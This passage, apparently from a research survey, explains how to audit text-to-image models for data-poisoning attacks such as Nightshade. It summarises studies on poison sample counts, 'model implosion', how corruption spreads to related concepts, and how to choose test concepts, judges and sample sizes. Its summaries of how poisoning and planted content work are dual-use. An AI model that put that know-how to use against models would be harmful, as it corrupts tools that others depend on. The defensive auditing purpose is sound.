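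The lack of clean data probably explains most of the difference. Neither team tested this directly by training one model on the same poison with and without the 100,000 clean pairs.

The two set-ups also correspond to different attackers. Nightshade's users depend on a developer collecting their images along with many others. The CISPA attacker controls the whole fine-tuning process and might upload the finished model to a public site for others to download. In such a model, even control concepts may be damaged, and an auditor who used them to estimate the ordinary failure rate would set it too high. Comparing the model with a clean reference model avoids that mistake.

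### When many attacks make a model collapse

A few attacks on one model can coexist. Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog" to produce cats and "fantasy art" to produce impressionism, and a prompt that named both gave a cat in a roughly impressionist style. With hundreds of attacks, the model stops drawing much that anyone can recognise. The team poisoned randomly chosen nouns in SDXL with 100 samples each and tested the model on 20,000 everyday captions:

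| Concepts poisoned | CLIP score for matching the prompt (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Random noise, for comparison | 0.20 | 49.4 |

Each attack is small, but attacks on 250 concepts add up to 25,000 poison samples, which is a fifth of the training data if the clean set held 100,000 pairs.

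Ding and colleagues, from the same group at Chicago, call the collapse "model implosion". They explain it by treating cross-attention as a matching problem between two graphs, or networks of linked points. The points in one graph are text embeddings, linked by how similar the texts are, and the points in the other are images in numerical form, linked by visual similarity. The model has to learn a rule that matches each text to a suitable image, using the captioned training images as examples.

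Two kinds of prior knowledge make the matching easier. A general-purpose model such as CLIP can already tell roughly which images fit which texts. And texts that are close together should lead to images that are close together. The team's measure, alignment difficulty, adds up how far the training data contradicts both:

AD = (α/N) Σᵢ D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − α)/N²) Σᵢ Σₖ |D(xᵢ, xₖ) − D(yᵢ, yₖ)|

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its caption and N is the number of training pairs. D is a distance calculated with CLIP and scaled to run from 0 to 1, and α, which the team set to 0.8, controls the weight of the first part. A cat photograph captioned "dog" adds to the first part because the image doesn't fit the caption. It also adds to the second because it looks unlike the real dog photographs, which have nearly the same captions.

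When an attack targets one concept, the measure hardly changes. Ding and colleagues show that it can rise by at most about α times the share of poisoned data, which comes to 0.008 when 1% of the data is poisoned. In their experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5, it rose from 0.441 to 0.444. They infer that the model can learn one false association as easily as a true one, without affecting other concepts. They tested this on five models, each with a different concept poisoned. For the poisoned concepts, 11.6% of images matched their prompts, compared with 83.2% for 500 unpoisoned concepts.

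The paper describes the effect on unpoisoned concepts as minimal, but a clean model scored 90%. By comparison, SDXL's distance table implies that one attack with 300 samples would lower the average over 2,000 concepts by only about two points. The larger drop from the clean model's 90% could reflect mild general damage or differences between training runs. An average over 500 nouns also does not show whether those nearest the target suffered more.

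For attacks on many concepts, the team proved that alignment difficulty can rise with the number poisoned. Their further claim, a conjecture, is that once the difficulty exceeds what the model can learn, the model settles on a blend of conflicting images that looks like nothing in particular. They tested this by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs, with 40 poison samples for each poisoned concept. The accuracy figures are for unpoisoned concepts:

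| Concepts poisoned | Poison as share of data | Mislabelled pairs: difficulty | Mislabelled pairs: accuracy | Disguised images: difficulty | Disguised images: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.441 | 90.0% | 0.441 | 90.0% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 65.6% | 0.446 | 71.7% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 43.5% | 0.453 | 62.5% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 34.0% | 0.465 | 54.8% |

Within each kind of poison, accuracy falls as difficulty rises, as predicted. Unpoisoned concepts did about as badly as poisoned ones. With 500 concepts poisoned by mislabelled pairs, 37.4% of the images for poisoned concepts matched their prompts, slightly more than for unpoisoned concepts. Maps of the image regions each word influenced became scattered noise. For prompts naming two objects, the maps for both words looked much the same, so the model no longer distinguished the words. After the attack that poisoned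 500 concepts with disguised images, further training on 30,000 clean pairs raised overall accuracy only from 56.6% to 73.3%.

The measure is less reliable for comparing different kinds of poison. Disguised images for 500 concepts had a difficulty of 0.465, slightly below the 0.470 for mislabelled pairs covering 100 concepts, but they reduced accuracy by about 11 points more. This is probably because the measure relies on CLIP, and the disguise changes the generator's representation of an image much more than CLIP's. Difficulty also depends only on the training data, so it cannot show whether one model is more fragile than another. After training on the same mislabelled data for 100 concepts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 65.6% accuracy on unpoisoned concepts and SDXL had 56.5%.

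The model did not collapse in a test on CIFAR10, a dataset with only ten classes. When Ding and colleagues poisoned all ten, alignment difficulty roughly tripled, from 0.138 to 0.433, but the model still drew recognisable objects. Accuracy on unpoisoned classes ranged between 62% and 87% as the number of poisoned classes grew, compared with 96% in the clean model. The researchers argue that a generator can easily learn ten simple associations, even when some are false.

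Overlapping damage from many separate attacks could explain much of the collapse without any limit on what the model can learn. In the SDXL distance table, about 70 of the 1,999 untargeted concepts, or 3.5%, are within a distance of 9 of the target. If an attacker poisons 100 concepts scattered at random, the chance that a given concept is out of range of all of them is roughly

0.965¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

Almost every concept would then be close enough to at least one target to risk damage, and most would be near several targets with different destinations. Ding and colleagues report that 78.4% of the nouns in a separate test list had no synonym among the 500 candidates for poisoning, but the damage extends well beyond synonyms. The estimate of how many concepts are near a target assumes that SDXL's distances carry over to their models. If they do, the two explanations are compatible, because overlapping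 attacks would supply the conflicting images that the model blends.

All of these tests used models with separate cross-attention layers. Duan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has shared layers instead. Those layers also use the same weights for every word, so there is no obvious reason why the corruption would stop spreading to related concepts.

### What predicts the links between artists and styles

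Poisoning an art style also damaged images generated from prompts that named only its artists, and poisoning "fantasy art" damaged images for the prompt "a dragon". Neither embedding distance nor Ding and colleagues' framework predicts the dragon result. The framework predicts that a single attack will not affect unpoisoned concepts, and their proof assumes that different concepts are completely separate, which excludes related concepts.

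Similarity between pictures explains the damage better. A clean model's paintings in the style of Michael Whelan probably look much like its fantasy art, so the two should be close by the CISPA measure. Van Gogh should be further from fantasy art, and the model poisoned for "fantasy art" still imitated him correctly. But the CISPA team tried the measure only on animals and vehicles, and no one appears to have calculated it for artists and styles.

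Embeddings might still explain the damage if their similarity is measured differently. Straight-line distance counts every difference between two embeddings, and a creature and a genre differ in many ways. The dot product in the formula for "puppy" depends on what the embeddings share. If "a dragon" and "fantasy art" share a strong component, training on one could affect the other even though their embeddings are far apart.

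A simpler possible explanation is that some poison captions mention the related concepts themselves. Nightshade takes its captions from real web images, and a caption about fantasy art may well mention a dragon or name an artist. Some of the damage to "a dragon" could then be direct poisoning. Removing every caption that mentions dragons or artists and repeating the attack would show how much of the damage remains. If most of the damage disappeared, the words that appear alongside a targeted concept in captions would predict it better than either kind of similarity.

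## Choosing which related concepts to test

An auditor who suspects an attack on "dog" can't test every word. A good list includes concepts related to dogs in different ways, along with some unrelated ones. "Puppy", "husky" and "wolf" are obvious choices, but the model may also link dogs to foxes, which look similar, or to leads, which appear in the same photographs.

The best-developed lists of related concepts come from research on concept erasure, in which a developer removes a concept from a trained model, for example to stop it imitating an artist. The researchers know which concept they edited, so they can measure what else changed. Four studies from 2025 are especially useful, although all of them worked mainly with an old model, Stable Diffusion 1.4.

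### Words with similar meanings

The easiest way to find candidates is to compute text embeddings for a long list of words with the model's encoder and sort them by distance from the suspected concept. To measure how much training data each concept had, Shan and colleagues treated two concepts as related if their embeddings were less than 4.8 apart, a cut-off they based on the distances between synonyms. Their poisoning results suggest that this is too strict for an audit, since damage was still common at distances of 6 to 9. The cut-off also applies only to the encoder they used. For a different model, an auditor can measure the distances between a few pairs of synonyms to gauge the scale, then pick some words from each distance band instead of just the nearest ones.

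The results depend on the word list. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) needed about 100 close relatives for each concept and tried four sources: CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408 text fragments, ChatGPT's suggestions, 3,000 common English words, and the 1,000 class names of ImageNet. Many of the CLIP fragments were meaningless, and ChatGPT's suggestions for "church" included near-synonyms such as "chapel" and "shrine". ImageNet worked best for objects, but the team did not use it for artistic styles.

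Distance misses concepts that belong together without being close in meaning, such as "a dragon" and "fantasy art". It can also miss a word because nobody put it on the list. A word hierarchy helps with the second problem because it systematically lists the suspect's parent ("animal"), children ("husky", "poodle") and siblings ("cat", "horse").

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark on such a hierarchy. They sorted 79 everyday objects into 11 groups, such as vehicles and furniture, and combined each object with sizes, colours and materials. This gave 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. They then erased concepts with six published methods and generated four images per prompt, or 20,224 for each edited model. They used CLIP and three visual question-answering models to check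 whether each image showed the object.

Erasing a parent concept often had little effect on its child concepts. With "vehicle" erased, CLIP still found a vehicle in 92–95% of the images for prompts such as "car" and "red car". The effect was stronger for kitchenware and for indoor objects such as books and clocks, where the figure was 57–66%. An auditor who suspects a broad word should therefore test it directly as well as its children, because the children can look normal even when the parent is corrupted.

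Erasing a concept also damaged others in the same category. When the team erased "cup", the share of "wine glass" images that CLIP recognised fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%, depending on the method. Erasing "red car" affected "red bus", and after erasing "blue couch" the models could no longer draw a blue chair. The concepts in each of these last two pairs share both a colour and a category, so the examples don't show which of the two caused the damage. Across the whole benchmark, the concepts nearest the erased one were damaged most, whether the team measured nearness by text embeddings or by how many words of the description had to change.

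### Concepts that look alike

An auditor who has a clean reference model can use its images to find related concepts that word lists miss. One way is the CISPA team's similarity score, which compares every image for one prompt with every image for another. Bui and colleagues used a simpler method. They generated 500 images of an English springer, a breed of spaniel, ran them through a classifier trained on ImageNet, and counted how often other classes appeared among the ten most likely labels for each image. "Clumber spaniel" appeared for 315 images, "English setter" for 160 and "border collie" for 39. For "cassette player", the related classes included "Polaroid camera" and "loudspeaker", which someone working from a dictionary might not have tried. The method can find only classes that the classifier was trained on, so an ImageNet classifier would not help with art styles.

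The team built five groups of five concepts this way, covering dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one concept at a time and measured what happened to the others:

Δ(a, b) = G₀(b) − Gₐ(b)

G₀(b) is the share of 500 images of concept b for which the classifier ranked b among its five most likely labels before the edit, and Gₐ(b) is the share after the team erased concept a. The values of Δ form a concept graph, with an arrow from each erased concept to each concept its erasure affects.

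Most of the large drops were within the erased concept's own group. Erasing "English springer" harmed the other four dog breeds and left most of the other 20 concepts almost unchanged. The exceptions were "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small shelter for church bells), which got worse whichever concept the team erased. The pattern held when they erased more distant concepts, including "Taylor Swift" and "gun", and when they repeated the tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1. More sensitive measures detected weak effects on concepts further from the erased one.

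The graph was also asymmetric: erasing concept a could harm concept b more than erasing b harmed a. Embedding distance and the CISPA score are the same in both directions, so neither can predict this difference. If an auditor starts with "dog", finds damage in "wolf" and begins to suspect that "wolf" was the real target, the list of related concepts needs to be measured again with "wolf" as the target.

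*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark that compares four kinds of relation: lookalike objects (cat and lynx), artists with similar styles (Monet and Pissarro), members of the same category (goldfish and guppy), and things that people mention together (lock and key). The team used language models and the ImageNet hierarchy to suggest over 100 concepts, then removed any that existing generators drew poorly. Each concept had more than ten prompts, with ten images per prompt.

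The team tested five erasure methods. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested concept when the prompt named a relative of the erased one:

| Erasure method | Lookalike objects | Similar artists | Things mentioned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
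| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

Scores fell more for artists than for lookalike objects under every method, although only by about one point with MACE. Scores for members of the same category fell from 92.1% to 66.9% with MACE and 36.7% with Receler. UCE did the least harm, partly because it made a weaker edit. CLIP still recognised the erased object in 42% of images with UCE, compared with 8% with Receler. Even UCE's effects were more visible than the table shows. After it erased "cat", an automatic score for freedom from visual defects fell from 88 to 72, and in side-by-side comparisons people preferred the original model's images of unerased concepts.

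Group averages hide large differences between related concepts. When UCE erased "goat", the recognition rate fell from 99% to 37% for "sheep" but only to 96% for "bighorn sheep". With AdvUnlearn, "sheep" stayed at 95%, while "ibex" fell from 46% to 14%. An auditor who tested only one of these animals could easily have picked one that was barely affected, so audits need several concepts for each kind of relation.

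### Concepts that go together

The concepts to test should include some that are associated with the suspected concept but don't look like it. For example, erasing "lock" reduced the recognition rate for "key" from 98% to between 30% and 83%, a link that a search for visually similar concepts would have missed. If the auditor can read the training captions, words that often appear alongside the suspected concept are good candidates. Otherwise, a language model or a reference book can suggest some. Someone should check the suggestions, because even EraseBench's published list has "violin" as a relative of "emerald", presumably by mistake.

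Prompts can also evoke a concept without naming it. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) erased Van Gogh's style from a model, then prompted it with "A painting of starry night." The picture still looked like a Van Gogh. An unedited model drew the Eiffel Tower when given a prompt about a musician in front of "a landmark of Paris."

To find such prompts, they had a language model write one that hinted at the concept without naming it, and gave it to the original generator. If a second model couldn't find the concept in the resulting picture, the language model tried again, up to five times. They wrote some of the prompts by hand or took them from an existing collection. They then scored 11 erasure methods on 18 objects, styles, characters and celebrities:

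M₂ = λ · cos(E(f(p)), E(f_C(p)))

Here p is the prompt, f is the original generator, f_C is the same generator with concept C erased, and E turns an image into a list of numbers. The cosine is high when the two images are alike. λ is 0 if the erased concept still appears and 1 if it doesn't, so a good erasure removes the concept and changes little else.

Indirect prompts easily brought back the removed styles. The methods scored 0.93–0.98 on a related measure when prompts named the style, but M₂ averaged only 0.18–0.58 on the indirect prompts. For Van Gogh, seven of the 11 methods scored zero. Greg Rutkowski, a contemporary fantasy illustrator, was much harder to evoke without his name, and ten methods scored above 0.7. Indirect prompts therefore work best for famous concepts with well-known associations.

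An auditor checking for poisoning can run the same search on the reference model, keep the prompts that make it draw the suspect concept, and give them to the suspect model. If "a painting of starry night" now produces a cartoon, the corruption has spread beyond the words "Van Gogh". If it still produces a painting in Van Gogh's style, the damage may be limited to his name.

### Control concepts

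A failed picture of a husky is weak evidence that the corruption has spread unless control concepts show how often the model ordinarily fails. Badly chosen controls, however, can be misleading.

Some concepts are too fragile to use as related concepts or controls. In Bui and colleagues' graph, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew a recognisable oboe or bell cote only about 60–80% of the time before any edit. When only the classifier's top label counted, the score for "oboe" fell by more than 30 points whichever concept the team erased. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the fragile pair was "bell cote" and "projector", so fragility depends on the model as well as the word. An auditor who tested "oboe" as a related concept could mistake the effect of almost any edit for spread. Using it as a control would make the model's ordinary failure rate look too high.

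Other concepts are too easy to draw. For the three erased animals that EraseBench reports in most detail, CLIP recognised every image of a house or a hot air balloon under all five erasure methods. Controls like these can show that a model hasn't collapsed, but they are unlikely to reveal mild general damage. It is better to match each related concept with an unrelated one that the reference model draws about equally well. If it draws huskies correctly 85% of the time, the control should have a similar rate.

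Studies disagree about how well unrelated concepts are preserved when another is erased. Saha and colleagues treated every concept except the erased one and its variants as one the model should preserve, and CLIP's recognition rate for those concepts fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%. Damage to closely related concepts can't explain such a large drop. "Cup", for example, shares its group with six of the 78 other objects, so even if the model failed on all six, the average would fall by only about seven points. Fuchi and Takagi found much less damage. For 10 of their 11 methods, the match between images and 1,000 everyday captions fell by less than 4% on average.

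The studies used several of the same methods on the same model, so the prompts may explain much of the difference in their results. Nearly all of Saha and colleagues' prompts described an object's size, colour or material, often in strange combinations such as a rubber giraffe. A model that has lost a little ability may still generate a correct image for "house" but fail on a harder description. Some controls should therefore have prompts as difficult as those for the related concepts.

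To test for an attack on an art style, an auditor needs both unrelated art styles and photographs of ordinary objects as controls. Shan and colleagues suggest that poisoning "fantasy art" slightly degrades all artwork. The auditor can use the unrelated styles to detect this wider damage and the photographs to check whether the whole model has got worse. If the auditor used only art styles as controls, they could mistake the general damage to art for the model's normal failure rate.

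### Wording the prompts

Related concepts and controls should have the same prompt templates, or a difference in wording could look like a difference in damage. EraseBench's prompts range from "A tiger." to a description of a tiger on a rocky outcrop surrounded by mountains. An auditor can use a similar mix of short and long prompts, and use each scene for both a related concept and a control.

The opening words of the test prompts also need to vary, because a model can link a planted image partly to a stock phrase, as may have happened with "a photo of a" in the CISPA experiment. If every prompt begins the same way, corruption triggered by the phrase could be mistaken for corruption of the concepts. Prompts such as "a watercolour of a husky" or "husky, snow" would help to distinguish the two.

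Prompts for related concepts should not contain the suspect word. If that word is "dog", the prompt "a husky, a large dog" mostly tests "dog" again. Names that contain the suspect word, such as "dog rose", are worth testing separately because the word itself could trigger the corruption.

Adding detail to a prompt can also change the test result. Saha and colleagues show a case in which every erasure method had stopped the model from drawing "a bird" but not "a red bird". When a prompt named two objects, a feature meant for one sometimes appeared on the other. For example, after "couch" was erased from a model, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant. Across the benchmark, CLIP found misplaced features of this kind in 35% of images from the original model and 52–61% from the edited ones. A few two-object prompts, each pairing a related concept with a control,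 could reveal similar interference in a poisoned model. The auditor should score these prompts separately, because a control in such a prompt no longer gives a clean baseline.

### How far erasure results apply to poisoning

None of these four studies tested a poisoned model. Poisoning redirects a concept to something else, whereas erasure usually aims to put nothing in particular in its place, and many erasure methods steer the concept towards an empty prompt.

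An experiment by Bui and colleagues partly fills this gap. They erased the same concept in seven ways, redirecting it to a synonym, two close relatives, a broader term, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt. Redirecting it to an unrelated concept harmed other concepts about as much as redirecting it to an empty prompt, and in every case the damage was mostly limited to nearby concepts. Nightshade also redirects concepts to unrelated ones, so this is fairly good evidence that an auditor can borrow lists of neighbours from erasure research. Redirecting a concept to a close relative, such as one spaniel breed to another, did the least damage to its neighbours, so an attack of that kind would probably leave fewer damaged concepts for an auditor to find.

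The percentages from erasure tests are much less transferable to poisoning. Many erasure methods include a step that protects other concepts, while in ordinary poisoning the only protection comes from the clean data in the same training run. Erasure also seems easier to get around by rewording. In Saha and colleagues' tests, CLIP still detected the erased object in 23–34% of the images for the object and its described variants, whereas Nightshade's damage hardly changed when prompts became more detailed.

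The contrast is sharper for art styles. Erased styles often came back when a prompt only hinted at them, whereas the Chicago team's poisoned styles stayed corrupted in most images even when the prompt named only an artist. This may be because poison captions can mention artists and subjects directly, while erasure often starts from little more than the concept's name. An auditor who relies on erasure results could therefore give too little weight to associations.

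When the aim is to erase "cat", EraseBench counts a model's failure to generate a kitten as a success, because "kitten" is nearly a synonym, but in a poisoning audit the same failure is damage. Both the near-synonyms and the lookalikes in an erasure benchmark are therefore useful as related concepts.

Erasure lists usually omit the destination concept, which is what the poisoned model draws in place of the targeted concept. Poisoning can also damage this concept, and the auditor can add it to the list after seeing what the suspect model draws.

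### A test list for "cubism"

Suppose an auditor suspects an attack on "cubism", the early twentieth-century style that breaks objects into flat, angular pieces. This list has 20 related concepts and six controls:

| Relation to cubism | Concepts to test |
|---|---|
| Branches of the style | analytic cubism, synthetic cubism |
| Broader terms | abstract art, modern art |
| Neighbouring movements | futurism, expressionism, suprematism |
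| Artists, with no style named | Pablo Picasso, Georges Braque, Juan Gris, Fernand Léger |
| Famous works | *Guernica*, *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* |
| Description without the name | a guitar and a bottle broken into flat, overlapping brown and grey planes |
| Lookalikes | stained glass, low-poly computer art, a patchwork quilt |
| Associated subjects | an African mask, a still life with a guitar |
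| Possible destination | cartoon |
| Controls from art | a Japanese woodblock print, a Baroque portrait, a botanical watercolour |
| Controls outside art | photographs of a seashell, a bicycle and a lighthouse |

The artists matter most after the style itself, because poisoned styles strongly affected artist prompts in Shan and colleagues' tests. Picasso painted in many styles, so a clean model may not always give prompts with his name a cubist look. Braque and Gris are more closely tied to cubism. Suprematism is on the list because of its geometric shapes. When Amara and colleagues erased Wassily Kandinsky from image generators, all five erasure methods also harmed imitations of Kazimir Malevich, who founded suprematism. "Cartoon" was the destination in one of Shan and colleagues' example attacks on cubism. They also describe "seashell" as far from most other concepts in embedding space,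 which makes it a useful control.

The auditor should first generate images of everything on the list with the reference model. If it can't produce a recognisable Léger, for example, that prompt will reveal little about the suspect model and the auditor should replace it. The text embeddings are also worth computing at this stage. If all 20 related concepts are close to "cubism", the auditor should add some that are more distant, and if a control is unexpectedly close, the auditor should replace it.

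The groups help separate different kinds of damage. If the branches and artists failed while both sets of controls stayed intact, that would fit corruption spreading from "cubism". If the woodblock print and the Baroque portrait also got worse but the photographs didn't, the damage would extend to art in general. If only "cubism" failed, the auditor would have little evidence of spread, but an attack designed to limit spread would still be possible.

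The auditor may have to change the list after seeing the first images. If the suspect model draws "cubism" as Japanese woodblock prints, that style is probably the destination and can no longer serve as a control. The auditor would move it to the related concepts, add a few concepts related to it, such as the artist Hokusai, and choose another art style as the new control.

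## Scoring the images and telling planted damage from other faults

The failure rate an auditor finds depends partly on who or what judges the images. Given the prompt "a husky", a poisoned model might produce a cat, a shapeless animal or a husky with six legs, and scoring methods differ in how they rate these images. The auditor has to account for the judge's mistakes before deciding that a concept fails too often, and then consider what besides planted images could have caused the failures.

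### Scores from CLIP and FID

Shan and colleagues used CLIP mainly as a classifier. CLIP turns the image and each label on a fixed list into embeddings, then picks the label whose embedding points in the direction closest to the image's:

label(x) = argmax_c cos(E(x), T(c))

E(x) is the embedding of image x and T(c) is the embedding of label c. An image fails if CLIP assigns it any label other than the requested concept. The team generated 1,000 images for each targeted concept, and the candidate labels were 91 objects and 30 art styles. Even their clean models failed this test up to 8% of the time.

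CLIP always assigns a label from the list, so a malformed image can still count as correct. An image of a six-legged dog matches "dog" better than "boat", so it passes.

The list of labels also leaves a gap in the evidence on spread. The distance table covers about 2,000 concepts, but "puppy", "husky" and "wolf" are not among the 91 objects, and Shan and colleagues do not explain how they scored such concepts. With 2,000 labels, CLIP would have had to choose among many near-synonyms, and a failure rate of only 5% for distant concepts would be surprisingly low. If they instead accepted "dog" as a correct label for a husky, a husky that had turned into a poodle would not count as a failure. Neither possibility explains why failures rise with the amount of poison, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact rates. An auditor should measure the ordinary failure rate with their own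 labels and reference model instead of using the 5%.

CLIP can also give an alignment score, the cosine similarity between the image and the whole prompt. Clean SDXL images score only 0.13 higher than random noise, so if a model drew pure noise for 71 of 2,000 concepts, its average score over all 2,000 would fall by less than 0.005.

FID ignores the prompts altogether. It summarises a set of real images and a set of generated ones by the mean μ and covariance Σ of their visual features, and measures the gap:

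FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated. A model that drew cats for every dog prompt and dogs for every cat prompt could still have a good FID.

### Human raters

Shan and colleagues asked 185 people to rate 20 images each on a five-point scale. An image counted as a failure if the rater chose one of the two lowest answers for how accurately the prompt described it. Human ratings generally showed more failures than CLIP did.

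At 50 poison samples, raters also considered only 20% of the "correct" images usable. Since 70–80% of all images had failed outright, only about four to six in every hundred were usable. The team reports no usability figure for clean models, so some of the shortfall may be normal for generators of that period. The drop from 40% usable at 25 samples to 20% at 50 is better evidence of damage.

An audit that records only whether the right object appears would miss this. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked raters separately whether each image matched its prompt and whether the objects in it were well formed. They separated the questions so that poor drawing wouldn't affect the first answer, but an auditor can use both answers.

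Raters should see images from the suspect and reference models in random order, without knowing which model made each one. Human raters make mistakes too. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), individual annotators matched the consensus of the others 94.8% of the time.

### Vision-language models as judges

Because human rating is slow, many recent studies use vision-language models that answer questions about an image. One common method, VQAScore, scores an image by the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation* (2024) found that VQAScore followed human ratings much better than CLIP's alignment score did. Saxon et al. (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, found that other question-answering methods did not clearly beat CLIP on difficult errors that generators make naturally.

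Newer judges do well on simple questions. In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), a judge matched human raters on 91% of 120 images when asked whether an unwanted concept was gone. On the more detailed checklists in *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a test of generators that work from several reference images, three leading commercial models agreed with people about 85% of the time. Agreement also depends on the judge. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) compared four judges on the same human-labelled images, and their agreement with people ranged from 0.47 to 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

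These judges are weaker at spotting malformed objects. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that they followed human ratings fairly closely on whether an image fitted its prompt, but were too lenient about visual defects. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) edited pictures to give animals and objects the wrong number of parts. Sixteen vision-language models counted correctly in 91.6% of ordinary pictures but only 49.5% of the edited ones, compared with 97.5% for people. Most of the wrong answers were the usual number for that object. Warning the models about altered pictures raised their accuracy by only 4.3 points. They overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, so they may be more likely to miss a three-legged dog than a six-legged one.

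A model scoring images can also answer from prior knowledge instead of from what the picture shows. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered only 57.7% of questions about whether an object was present when an edited image contradicted what was usually true. A poisoned generator could produce similar images, such as a cat on a lead beside a kennel, where everything except the animal suggests a dog.

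Better questions remove some of these problems. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions because vision-language models tend to answer "yes". An auditor can instead ask "What animal is this?", which also records what the generator drew in place of a husky. In tests of trigger backdoors, *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to score separately whether the planted content appeared, whether the image still matched the rest of the prompt, and whether the generator still worked on clean prompts. If the prompt is "a husky in the snow", an image of a cat in the snow suggests that something has replaced the husky, while a grey blur suggests more general damage.

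Some planted content leaves the requested object in place. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) describes poison that adds Coca-Cola logos to pictures of "soda". Such an image passes any test for soda, so the auditor also needs an open question such as "What else is in this picture?" The researchers scored 79,200 generated images by hand.

Duan and colleagues' two-out-of-three vote among judge models protects against one model's random errors but not against errors that all three share. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), pairs of judges agreed 74% of the time about which of two images expressed a value more strongly, but their majority vote had a kappa of 0.15 with the human majority, lower than the best single judge's 0.30. That question is much more subjective than whether a picture shows a dog, so the gap is probably smaller in a poisoning audit.

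### Judges that fall behind newer generators

A judge can also become less accurate as generators change. GenEval, a popular test from 2023, uses an object detector trained on ordinary photographs, with CLIP to identify colours. Kamath and colleagues checked it against over 23,000 human annotations. Its score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was within three points of the human score, but its score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, released in 2025, was 75.4%, compared with a human score of 93.1%. In one example, GenEval failed to detect the dining table in a correct picture of one.

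*EPIC* (2026) supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. It did not re-examine the images that had passed, so the result doesn't show how many failures GenEval missed.

An audit usually compares a newer model with an older reference, and an outdated judge may fail more of the newer model's images just because they look unfamiliar. Auditors could mistake that difference for damage. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of one vision-language judge and found that VQAScore became less accurate on generators released after the judge. Asking about each object, attribute and relation separately reduced the problem. They also recommend judges with public weights, because a company can change or withdraw a commercial model, making the test impossible to repeat.

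### Correcting the failure rate

Overall agreement with people says little about a judge when failures are rare. If 5% of images are bad, a judge that passed every image would agree with people 95% of the time and catch nothing. The auditor needs two separate figures: s, the share of real failures that the judge catches, and c, the share of good images that it passes. If the judge fails a share r of all the images, the estimated true failure rate is

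f = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the same correction in terms of correct answers. If a judge catches 90% of real failures and passes 95% of good images, a raw failure rate of 22% corresponds to a true rate of 20%. A raw rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of zero, because the judge's false alarms account for all of it.

The correction becomes unstable when s + c is close to 1, since the judge is then barely better than guessing. It can also mislead if the auditor measures s and c on one model and applies them to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used the same judge on two text models' answers to biology questions and found that s + c − 1 was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same correction for both models gave the wrong ranking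 with high confidence. Image judges could have the same problem, so people should label a sample from both the suspect and the reference model. A random sample of 200 images from a healthy model might contain only about ten failures, too few to estimate s well. The auditor may therefore need to add more images that the judge failed and weight the results accordingly.

### How many images each concept needs

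With 100 Nightshade samples, concepts at a distance of 6 to 9 from the target failed 22% of the time, compared with about 5% for distant concepts. Detecting that difference is a reasonable goal for an audit. If p₀ is the ordinary failure rate and p₁ is the rate the auditor wants to detect, the number of images needed per concept is roughly

n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

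For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detection, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 1.282, which gives 28 images per concept. An auditor who tests 71 concepts this way should expect three or four false alarms from a clean model. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the auditor can divide the 5% by 71, which raises the requirement to 53 images per concept.

The formula relies on an approximation that is poor for rare failures. Exact binomial calculations give somewhat higher numbers:

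| Images per concept | Failures needed to flag it | Chance of flagging a healthy concept | Chance of flagging a concept that fails 22% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 4 | 4.9% | 89% |
| 35 | 5 | 2.9% | 91% |
| 53 | 10 | 0.03% | 76% |
| 68 | 11 | 0.05% | 91% |

The stricter test needs 68 images per concept rather than 53, or 4,828 images for all 71. The auditor can use fewer images by generating 28 per concept, then testing the flagged concepts again with new images. Reusing the first batch would bias the second test, because the auditor chose those concepts for their bad results in that batch.

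These numbers assume that the auditor already knows the 5% rate. If the auditor has to estimate it from the reference model, a direct comparison needs about 68 images from each model, before any correction for testing many concepts. Judge errors also increase the number of images needed. With a judge that is right about 85% of the time on both good and bad images, true rates of 5% and 22% become raw rates of about 18% and 30%, and the 28 images become about 107.

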